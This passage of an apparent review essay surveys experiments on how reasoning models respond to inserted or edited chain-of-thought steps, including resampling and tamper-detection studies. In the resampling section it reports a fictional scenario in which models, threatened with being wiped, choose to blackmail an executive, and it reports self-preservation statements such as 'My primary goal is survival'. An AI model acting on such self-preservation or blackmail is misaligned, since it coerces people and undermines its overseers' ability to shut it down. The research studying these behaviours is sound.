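Larger models were no better at recovering from short irrelevant text. When the experimenters inserted only the first 10% of an irrelevant chain, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Larger models also did no better, or did worse, in two other families, EXAONE Deep and s1.1 (Qwen models fine-tuned on written reasoning).

Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of the failures, it kept working on the irrelevant question. It reconsidered its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, it identified the question as the wrong one. In nine more, it returned to the right question only in its final response, and the other five were lucky guesses.

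Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 after incorrect and full-length misdirecting text, and by 0.02 to 0.13 after the other kinds. Even then, accuracy after the incorrect and misdirecting texts was at most about half of what the models achieved unaided. A general instruction to look out for mistakes had almost no effect.

The full-length texts also combine bad reasoning with a finished answer. Both the misdirecting and the incorrect example end with a "Final Answer" heading and a boxed result, so the model could stop reasoning and copy the result. Garcia's work on answer lines suggests that a finished answer alone would mislead many small models. Copying can't explain the harm from the first 10% of an irrelevant chain, which would rarely contain an answer.

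### Position, length and the choice of questions

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, varied several of these conditions in one experiment, and their results largely reconcile the other two. They took chains from 15 open-weight reasoning models and inserted into each a passage that the same model had written about a different question. The passage was a fifth as long as the chain it came from and followed the words "Wait. Let me think". On 200 mathematics questions that every model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, the models recovered in 74.9% of cases on average.

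Recovery depended heavily on the position of the passage. The first three columns show the percentage of recoveries by where the passage began. In the last column, the passage came near the start, after the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning.

| Model | At the start | At 20% | At 60% | At the start, own opening kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 44.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 |
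| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 48.5 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 21.0 | 70.5 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.0 | 79.5 | 88.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| AM-Thinking 32B | 16.5 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 55.0 |

Reasoning models usually begin by restating the question. Li and Goyal suggest that this restatement anchors the later reasoning, and keeping it raised the recovery of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 21.0% to 74.5%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because some models did worse in the second run even with late passages, where their own opening was in place both times, so the two runs must have differed in some other way too. Von Recum and colleagues made no edit before the 10% point, by which time a model would normally have written its restatement, while Yang and colleagues inserted their text before the model had written anything.

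Position also seems to explain the opposite trends with model size. Among the three DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models, the largest did worst when the passage came at the start, as Yang and colleagues found, but best when it came 60% of the way through, as von Recum and colleagues found. Across model families, size predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking had the highest average score on standard mathematics tests but recovered in only a third of cases, while the small Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered.

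The length of the inserted text made a smaller difference. On a harder selection of questions, doubling the length of the passage inserted at the start lowered recovery from 38.4% to 25.6% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only from 50.0% to 44.8% for QwQ. Most of the edits by von Recum and colleagues were much shorter than either passage, often a single sentence. This difference in length probably explains why QwQ kept above 99% accuracy after five wrong steps on logic puzzles, but recovered in only 79.5% of cases when Li and Goyal inserted a long passage a fifth of the way through.

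Recovery rates also depend on the choice of questions. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model recovered in 69.8% of cases on questions that all 15 models reliably solved, and in 45.6% on questions that it had answered correctly at least once but often got wrong. Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than the inserted passage, since a model that returns to a hard question may still fail to solve it. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, whereas Yang and colleagues used whole question sets. The comparison with unaided accuracy accounts for questions that a model could never solve, but not for those it solves only with a long, undisturbed chain. Jia and Mu had also found that a small DeepSeek-distilled model followed errors most often on its hardest question set.

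Recovery depended little on which model wrote the passages. When Li and Goyal took them from other reasoning models, QwQ's recovery rate fell from 79.7% to 77.8%, and the rates of most other models changed by less than five percentage points. Von Recum and colleagues used a chat model to write several of their edits, and its style may have made those edits easier to detect. Whether a model can recognize tampering when asked is a separate question.

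### Mistakes the models made themselves

These experiments all inserted material into the chain, but a model's own failed attempts can be harder to recover from. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took 80 incorrect chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B on American competition mathematics. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet find a failed branch, a line of reasoning the model had tried and abandoned. The models then continued eight times from just after the branch, with the branch kept, replaced by a short summary, or removed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

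| Model | Failed branch | Kept | Summarized | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias the reasoning after the model abandons it. The results fit this explanation, but deleting the branch also means restarting from an earlier point in a chain known to fail. Deleting an equally long stretch that wasn't a failed branch would show how much of the gain comes from restarting earlier.

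Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, found that where a model restarts can greatly affect whether it succeeds. They took Qwen3-4B's failed chains on problems from a 2026 mathematics contest, cut them at ten points, and had the model continue. In the chains they show, the success rate was high after early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low for later ones. Their limit on total length left the model less room after a late cut, which may account for part of the drop.

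They also tried to correct the failed chains by adding words. "Wait" and "Hmm" worked about as well as "turtle", and none of them did noticeably better than adding nothing. The same words worked much better when sent as a new user message. These results are consistent with the 20.5-point gain after an unrelated sentence, because there the model only had to detect a change of subject, whereas every sentence in its own failed solution is about the right problem.

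Feng and colleagues compared 16 chains for each question from ten reasoning models. For most of the models, chains with a larger share of reviewing were correct less often. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics. A model may review more because it is already struggling, so the correlation doesn't show that reviewing is harmful. But it is evidence against using expressions of doubt as a measure of sound reasoning.

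Phan and colleagues' figures for unedited chains are consistent with this. When their four models' thinking went wrong on GSM8K, the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of cases. That is far below the 55% to 78% they report for inserted errors in the DeepSeek-distilled models, although the percentages have different denominators. Inserted errors also usually occur in problems the model can solve, whereas natural errors are more common in problems it can't. A high recovery rate from inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will catch its own.

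Training can improve recovery. Li and Goyal trained small models on solutions by AM-Thinking, and the small models inherited its poor recovery even though all the solutions were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 percentage points, with much smaller gains on ordinary problems. Li and Goyal suspect that reinforcement learning helps because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts, while imitation shows it only successful ones. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which the model is trained to reach the right answer from the opening of a failed solution.

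## Whether edited text tests the model's own reasoning

A model's response to an inserted sentence may show only how it treats text it would not have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to handwritten edits, including those in Anthropic's 2023 experiment. They call an edit off-policy if the model would have been unlikely to write the text at that point, and on-policy if it plausibly could have. By this definition, even a sentence from the same model's reasoning in another context is off-policy.

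The objection is about how well the inserted text fits what comes before it, not who wrote it. If an experimenter typed exactly the sentence the model was about to write, the model would have the same input and produce the same range of continuations.

### Resampling a sentence

Macar and colleagues replace handwriting with resampling, which works as follows:

1. Cut the chain at a chosen point.
2. Have the model write many alternative next sentences from there.
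3. Keep the sentences that express the wanted idea, such as doubt. A program picks them out by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists.
4. Let the model continue from the sentences kept, and compare the outcomes with those of the original chain.

Macar and colleagues tried this on open reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model is an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In some chains, the model decides to blackmail him. In a second scenario, the unwanted behavior is whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage either behavior, for example by raising an ethical question or suggesting a pause.

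Inserting handwritten sentences, sentences from other models or sentences from the same model's other chains barely changed how often the behavior occurred. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated the behavior. The table shows, in percent, how the models reacted immediately after the insertion.

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing |
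|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 64.7 | 78.5 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 62.0 | 77.8 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 7.1 | 21.1 | 5.5 | 67.4 | 87.4 |

The models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. But in the blackmail scenario, both kinds changed the immediate plan about equally often, at 64.7% and 67.4%. The labels behind these figures cover only the 128 characters on either side of the insertion, so a model could have changed its plan and later returned to the original.

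The resampled sentences may also have been more specific than the handwritten ones. In one chain, the resampled sentence after a suggestion that Kyle's girlfriend might have his passcode was "However, that's speculative." A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." An objection to a particular idea would probably influence the answer more than general doubt, whatever its source. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, and these were still less effective than resampled ones. This suggests that choosing likely words isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether resampled sentences work better because they fit the model's reasoning or because they are more specific.

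The pattern also changed on mathematics, the subject of most step-editing experiments. The models ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences there and 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Their finding that handwritten edits understate the influence of reasoning therefore applies to decisions like Alex's but may not extend to mathematics.

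Resampling is also a poor way to study rare mistakes. If a model wrote 42 + 14 = 54 once in 100,000 attempts, an experimenter would need about ten million attempts to collect 100 examples. For a strong model, almost any false sum this simple is off-policy. Researchers who want natural mistakes have to start from chains that failed without being edited, as Feng and colleagues did.

Macar and colleagues also tried a compromise, using misleading text that the model had written itself. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions, they chose a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied the beginning of the chain and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more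 often as the supplied beginning got longer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Reasoning can evidently lead a model to a wrong answer without a conspicuous error like the 54.

### When a removed idea returns

A model can undo an edit by rewriting the removed step. Suppose an experimenter replaces "42 + 14 = 56" with a harmless remark, and the model calculates 56 two sentences later. It still answers 28, so the sum looks unnecessary even though the model needed it.

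Macar and colleagues use a resilience score to measure how persistently a model restates an idea after it is removed. They remove a sentence, have the model continue from that point, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If it is similar enough, they remove it too and have the model continue from there. The score is the number of rounds before the new text contains no similar enough sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest scores in all four models tested, at about one to four rounds.

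To find out how much an idea matters, they then used only the continuations in which it never returned. If P(a) is the probability of outcome a with the original sentence and P′(a) the probability without the idea, then

importance = Σ P′(a) · ln(P′(a) ÷ P(a)), summed over all outcomes.

For example, if blackmail occurs in 60% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, and all other outcomes are grouped together, the importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.02. Self-preservation sentences scored only 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points when there are two about equally likely outcomes. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to threaten Kyle by email, scored higher. When Macar and colleagues didn't exclude continuations in which the idea returned, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, so a single deletion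 or replacement can hide which steps matter.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had introduced the simpler measure, which requires only that the replacement sentence differ in meaning from the original. They applied it to 20 chains from the same DeepSeek model on ten hard mathematics problems, comparing 100 continuations with each sentence and 100 without it. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered something had the largest effect, and calculations had less. When they instead stopped the chain after each sentence and forced an answer, much like Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, calculations had the largest effect.

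The two results are compatible if an earlier plan usually determines the calculation. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first planned to count four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. With that plan, the model will calculate 5 × 4 = 20 however it words the step.

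But a wrong number could still do harm in a step that has low importance on this measure. Resampling tests whether the model needed to write a calculation there at all, by replacing it with something else the model might well have written. The replacement is seldom a false sum, so resampling rarely tests what happens if the step is wrong, as changing 56 to 54 does.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing each sentence with 100 continuations would take about 14,400 continuations per chain.

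### Asking models whether their reasoning has changed

Models might behave differently in a test if they could tell that someone had edited their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested for this ability in four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3. The questions came from graduate-level science, a broad set of difficult exam subjects and a mathematics contest.

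Napa and colleagues modified a random half of the chains, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They warned the models that someone might have changed the reasoning. In one version of the test, each model received a finished chain and then judged whether it had been changed. In the other, it received the first half of a chain, completed the reasoning and then gave its judgment.

Accuracy was usually only modestly above 50%, and often not significantly so. Even when the experimenters deleted the second half of a finished chain or replaced the whole chain with another model's, most results on the science and exam questions were close to chance. The models did better when the experimenters inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. When the inserted sentence concerned the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, accuracy in the half-chain version fell below chance.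 Without a warning, the models didn't comment on the changes.

Locating a change was usually harder still. Napa and colleagues told the models the type of edit and asked where it was. On the exam questions, the models located the irrelevant sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. In one exception, Kimi K2.5 identified a deletion because the reasoning went through the answer options in order and skipped H.

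The models were about as good at detecting changes to other models' chains as to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that detection depends on a general ability to recognize odd reasoning and that self-awareness plays no role. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. Each condition had about 200 questions, so a difference under roughly ten percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. The researchers also told the models when a chain came from another model, so the two conditions differed in more than authorship.

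None of the edits was a plainly false step like 42 + 14 = 54. A model that writes "that sum is wrong" has detected an error, but it can do so without suspecting that someone else wrote the step. A model could therefore show the bursts of doubt that von Recum and colleagues recorded after an intrusion and still detect tampering at a rate near chance.

### Unprompted reactions to altered words

Asking a model directly about tampering can prompt suspicion. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) avoided this by altering a model's answer as the model wrote it and watching for unprompted reactions. Whenever the model wrote "the", a program replaced it with another word, such as "canoe". Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open-weight models, using simple factual questions, and had three language models label the results by vote.

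Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of the replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Between 12% and 48% still gave the right answer, and 1% to 46% remarked that a word was out of place. Across all models, fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been substituted. Asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." Other models explained the odd word as a typo, a joke they had made or a mistake in the user's question.

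Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln(p) for a token the model gave probability p. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a substitution was higher than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. An increase of 0.54 means the typical probability of the chosen tokens fell by about 42%. The models with the largest increases weren't the ones that commented most.

Cetoli interprets this as the models detecting the interference without being able to report it. A simpler explanation is that nonsense from any source makes the words after it harder to predict. The substitutions also continued while the model was trying to comment, which led one model to write "Lantern is replaced with lantern." The method therefore partly explains why explicit reports were so rare. Because Cetoli altered answers instead of reasoning, the results are only indirect evidence about edited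 chains.

### When an edit changes the mechanism

A model can respond internally to an edit it never mentions. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that editing a step can change how much the model relies on that step. They had OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain gives 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546.

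In their first experiment, the researchers changed a digit in one step and checked only the next result. If 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that relies on the written number should write 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. When it only had to copy the final sum from the previous sentence, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

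After inserting an error, Kang and colleagues let the model write the rest of the chain. In a sample of 60 continuations that they labeled by hand, the model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer by another route. In one case, the edit turned 252 + 175 into a sum that began 252 + 500, and the model subtracted 325 to reach the correct 427. Kang and colleagues think the model was justifying an answer it had already worked out. It could equally have been repairing the calculation in an unusual way, since 500 − 325 is 175.

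The main experiment manipulates attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to what a transformer computes next. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems and imposed them on the model while it processed an edited chain. The table shows how often the model followed the edit in the second addition, such as 611 + 30.

| Attention pattern | Followed the edit |
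|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from edited chains | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited chains | 73.3% |

The model usually used the false number when it had to keep the attention pattern it has in an unedited chain, but usually didn't when it could adjust its attention. The control in the middle row shows that fixing the attention pattern alone doesn't make the model follow the edit. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model normally relies on the step and shifts to other information when the number looks wrong.

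In another experiment, the researchers altered the number's internal representation at different layers of the model instead of changing the text. The model mostly followed alterations made in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave its original result for alterations in earlier or later layers. The researchers suggest that the early layers check for inconsistencies, so alterations made after those layers are not detected.

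However, fixing a model's attention is much more drastic than changing a digit, and it prevents the model from checking the number against the question as it normally might. The 73.3% could therefore overstate how much the model relies on the step when nobody interferes. The evidence also comes from one easy task, and most other steps showed the effect less clearly.

Still, the argument weakens conclusions drawn from low flip rates more than it weakens others. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have depended on the original step and switched to another source only because of the edit, so a low flip rate is weak evidence that the model did not use the chain. By contrast, if GPT-4o-mini halves 54 and answers 27, the written number clearly affected the answer, though the model might have relied on it less if it had been correct.

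### Wrong steps that come from outside

Even if edits show only how a model treats text it didn't write, this is useful to know, because models now work with a lot of such text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that when Claude calls a tool, such as a weather service, the result arrives partway through its response and Claude continues reasoning from there. Retrieved documents can arrive in the same way. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises developers to use only tool results to supply files that Claude shouldn't automatically trust.

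A model can also pick up mistakes from other models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), an agent has been able since October to write a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. If one agent wrongly reports 54 buttons, the next may halve that number. Claude Fable 5.2 can also read the earlier reasoning of several other Claude models when a conversation moves to it, so continuing another model's chain of thought, as in von Recum and colleagues' experiment, now happens in ordinary use.

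For these uses, it doesn't matter that the model would never have written the 54 itself. But the usual tests present an edited step as the model's own words, whereas a tool result carries a label. Models may be more likely to question labeled material, as the "blind spot" for their own errors in *Self-Correction Bench* suggests. Putting the same false sum in a tool result would better test how a model handles a faulty tool.

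### Access to closed models' reasoning

Outside researchers can't run the original kind of test on the reasoning of Anthropic's leading models. No setting returns Claude's full chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they can't edit or rearrange and must return when Claude is using tools. Claude models from version 4.6 onward also reject requests to continue an answer that the developer has begun. Earlier models accept them, but only with thinking turned off.

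The restrictions now extend to the text before the reasoning. Since November 9, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted-access Claude Mythos 5.2 have by default returned an error when a developer changes an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed it. Developers can have the reasoning dropped instead, but Claude then continues without it. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says the restriction is meant to prevent distillation, the use of one model's output to train another without permission, because a user could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning.

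OpenAI similarly provides summaries but not the raw reasoning, according to its guide *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes how developers nevertheless receive the full reasoning in encrypted form.

These limits rule out resampling as well as handwritten edits, since both require continuing from a chosen point in the chain. Fable 5.2 also rejects changes to the setting that controls randomness, so experimenters can't copy Garcia's method of always taking the most likely token.

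The published evidence on edits inside a model's reasoning therefore comes mainly from open-weight models. Cui and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini altered reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and Aravindan and Kejriwal gave GPT-5.2 partial solutions from a dataset. Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading closed models are best at detecting edits, but could not test them. Researchers at the companies can still run such experiments, as Anthropic's did in 2023. Outsiders can put a false sum in a question, a document or a tool result and see whether the answer changes, but this tests how the model handles other people's mistakes.

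## What a changed answer says about understanding

When GPT-4o-mini halved the false 54 and answered 27, it missed an error that most people who can add could have caught. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't really understand addition. The argument from fragility runs as follows:

1. Anyone who understands a concept notices a small error in applying it, or gets the right result anyway.
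2. Chat models often do neither.
3. So chat models lack a robust understanding of the concepts they use.

Aravindan and Kejriwal found that, on school arithmetic, the second premise holds mainly for small models. It might also hold for larger models on harder questions. The first premise is more difficult to assess because it depends on what counts as understanding.

### Four abilities to test

Researchers have no agreed definition of understanding, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It cites Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who describe understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal models of the outside world and the self. An experimenter who sees only a chat model's text can't inspect such internal models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the common philosophical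 idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. This grasp lets someone handle new situations and work out what would happen if things were different.

An experimenter can test for both. On a working definition, a model understands a concept to the extent that it has these four abilities:

| Ability | Test with the buttons problem |
|---|---|
| Use the concept in new cases | Solve a problem of the same kind about money or distance |
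| Respond to relevant changes | Answer 32 when Mark starts with 16 buttons |
| Ignore irrelevant changes | Still answer 28 when the buttons become marbles |
| Detect misuse | Point out that 42 + 14 is not 54 |

This definition makes understanding a matter of degree, and a model can have one ability without another. It leaves out consciousness, so anyone who thinks understanding requires experience will find it too weak. An altered step mainly tests the fourth ability. A model that fails that test may still have the other three, so it is too quick to conclude from fragility alone that the model does not understand.

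### Carrying on from a wrong step

The first premise is too strong as a claim about people. A bookkeeper who takes over a half-finished column of figures will often trust the subtotal, because rechecking everything takes time. To find out how unusual GPT-4o-mini's mistake is, an experimenter would have to give students who can add the same edited solutions and the same request to continue, then count how many halve the 54.

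The model may also have been following the instruction it was given. It was shown the start of a solution and asked to finish it, and 27 is the correct continuation of that start. But if this were the main cause, asking the model to look for mistakes should have made a large difference. In Yee and colleagues' experiment, doing so helped GPT-4 only a little and Llama 3 70B not at all. A model that was just following the instruction should also continue from every kind of false equation, but false equations did not harm GPT-4o-mini's answers when the right result was still in the text. It seems to have used whatever plausible figure was there without redoing the sum. Instruction-following is a better explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, which usually stopped writing as soon as an inserted sentence stated an answer.

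A model can also detect an error when someone asks about it and miss the same error while writing. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. The model explained it correctly but then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme. In the experiment by Yang, Lee and colleagues, larger reasoning models could similarly identify irrelevant text on request but followed it in their own thinking.

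"Notices" in the first premise can therefore mean either "can detect the error" or "detects it without being asked". The premise is plausible in the first sense, but continuation tests measure the second. An experimenter who wants to use a propagated error as evidence about understanding should also show the model 42 + 14 = 54 on its own and ask whether it is correct.

Direct questions can also mislead, however, because a correct final answer can hide a bad step even from a model whose only task is to check the steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* describes reasoning models that judged solutions with flawed steps and a correct final answer. The models routinely overlooked the flaws or invented justifications for them, often after working out the correct answer themselves. When the experimenters altered the models' internal representation of the final answer, the verdicts flipped.

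### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may say "the chickens crosses the road" and still know the rule. Critics have used the distinction to dismiss language models as evidence about human linguistic knowledge. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this dismissal premature. In the case of the false 54, the distinction favors the models, because a model could have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it.

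Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turned competence into a measurement. They divide the properties of a text into those that should determine the answer and those that shouldn't. The choice between "cross" and "crosses" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, while an added phrase such as "a genus of apes" makes no difference. The experimenter changes the model's internal representation of these properties and compares its answer with the one an ideal speaker would give after the same change:

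competence = average of S(model's answer, ideal answer) over many texts and changes.

In the simplest version, S is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't, so a model that agrees with the ideal speaker in nine cases out of ten scores 0.9. The measure covers both whether the model responds to relevant changes and whether it ignores irrelevant ones. It also avoids the problem of obedience, since nobody has told the model anything false. Davies and colleagues tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, early models that fill in missing words, so their results are mostly of historical interest. Altering a model's internal activity can also disturb more than the experimenter intends, as in Kang and colleagues' work on attention.

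The excuse that an error was only a slip in performance needs limits, or it would cover every failure. An error looks like a slip if the model gets the same sum right when asked separately, if its errors are scattered and don't all follow the same kind of trap, and if they become rarer when the model has more room to check. GPT-4o-mini almost certainly meets the first condition, since it solved nearly all the problems with intact openings. It doesn't meet the second, because its extra failures all came from false sums in the supplied text. So the model can add, but it doesn't reliably check sums it is given. By the working definition, this is a gap in its ability to detect misuse, though a much narrower one than not understanding addition.

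Ministral 3B, which Aravindan and Kejriwal never tested on the problems alone, could have lacked the competence or just failed to use it.

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* has some clearer candidates for performance errors. The experimenters gave five models logic problems in which familiar operators such as "and" and "or" had unfamiliar names. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on the problems that were seven operations deep, and in all 31 its reasoning was correct but its stated answer was wrong, so it had evidently applied the operators properly. But the same fault in all 31 cases suggests a specific weakness in getting from the last step to the stated answer, rather than random slips.

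### Rewording, recall and unchanged answers

A wrong answer after a faithful paraphrase is stronger evidence of weak understanding than a wrong answer after a false step. A model given a false step may have followed the error or failed to notice it. A faithful paraphrase introduces no error and keeps the right answer the same, so a model that changes its answer has reacted to wording it should have ignored.

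In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh reworded 677 GSM8K problems by either swapping the names or writing the numbers in a different format. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B changed between 28.8% and 45.1% of their answers. New number formats did more harm than new names. These rates are high for edits that should not matter, but the models are small, and separating the paraphrase's effect from chance would require comparison with repeated runs of the original wording.

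Paraphrasing a reasoning model's own chain gives less clear evidence, because some paraphrases lost details. By contrast, an answer that stays the same when irrelevant remarks are added suggests that the model relies on the relevant content, but the solutions in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test often already contained the answer.

Stability alone is also easy to achieve. A model that had memorized 28 as the answer to the buttons problem would still give it after any paraphrase, irrelevant remark or false sum. The memorization would show only when Mark started with 16 buttons and the model still answered 28. Someone claiming that a model understands the problem therefore needs to show both that its answer stays at 28 under changes that don't matter and that it moves to 32 when Mark starts with 16 buttons.

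Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tested 16 models with a change of the second kind. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model can no longer pick a familiar answer it associates with the question, but it can still work out the solution and reject the remaining options. The researchers report that this small change had strong effects.

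An unchanged answer after an edited step is also ambiguous, because the model may have recalled the answer or bypassed the step. Only self-correction shows that the model can detect misuse.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, looked for cases where a model's reasoning changes but its answer does not. They changed the question rather than a reasoning step, and the model stated its answer before writing its reasoning, the reverse of the usual order. In one version, they inserted random tokens amounting to 20% of the question's length, then replaced some of them with tokens chosen to change the reasoning as much as possible while preserving the answer. In another, they left the text unchanged and slightly altered the model's internal numerical representation of it.

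Jiang and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions the models had answered correctly, then disturbed them by inserting tokens or altering representations. Averaged over three sets of questions, the models gave the right answer with wrong reasoning in 3.7% to 13.7% of cases with inserted tokens and 5.8% to 15.2% with altered representations. The researchers conclude that models can be right for the wrong reasons and that the reasoning is only loosely connected to the answer.

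This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the model writes its answer before its reasoning. The answer can't depend on reasoning that comes later, so the experiment's design largely accounts for the loose connection between them. The experiment shows how reliably a model can justify an answer, which matters when people ask chatbots for explanations, but it doesn't show whether a model that reasons first uses its reasoning.

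The selected tokens also had only a modest advantage over random ones. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, they produced right answers with wrong reasoning in 14.7% of cases, compared with 10.0% for purely random tokens. In another 46.3% of cases, the selected tokens made the answer wrong, so the answers were not especially robust. The model had initially solved only 16.1% of the GSM8K problems because it had to answer without reasoning first.

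One of the paper's examples can be read more favorably to the model. Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2, which makes 16. The inserted tokens included "amps-bal" just before Jessica's name, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model treated this as a fourth person who also had 2 balloons. It reached 18, then wrote that this didn't match the stated 16 and that it should check the question again. The experimenters count this as wrong reasoning, and the sum was wrong. But the model had detected the conflict, and the limit of 256 tokens per reply may have cut off the reply before the model could resolve it.

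*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* keeps the normal order. One model solved puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, and a second model judged from the written reasoning alone whether the first had grasped the concept. This judgment disagreed with the correctness of the answer in 38% of 480 evaluations. That figure combines right answers after flawed reasoning with wrong answers after sound reasoning, and the second group would count as performance errors. It also depends on a language model's judgment, which Jia and Mu found unreliable in a similar role.

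### Correct definitions that models fail to apply

The study by Mancoridis and colleagues that included the ABAB rhyme gives the argument from fragility some independent support, because its tasks contained no planted errors. They use the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend, for cases where a model passes a test that would establish that a person understands a concept, but then misuses the concept.

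Potemkin understanding has a formal definition. Let f be a model's interpretation of a concept, a function that gives 1 to examples the model accepts and 0 to those it rejects, and let f\* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is f\*. School exams can serve as keystones because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model has potemkin understanding if f agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

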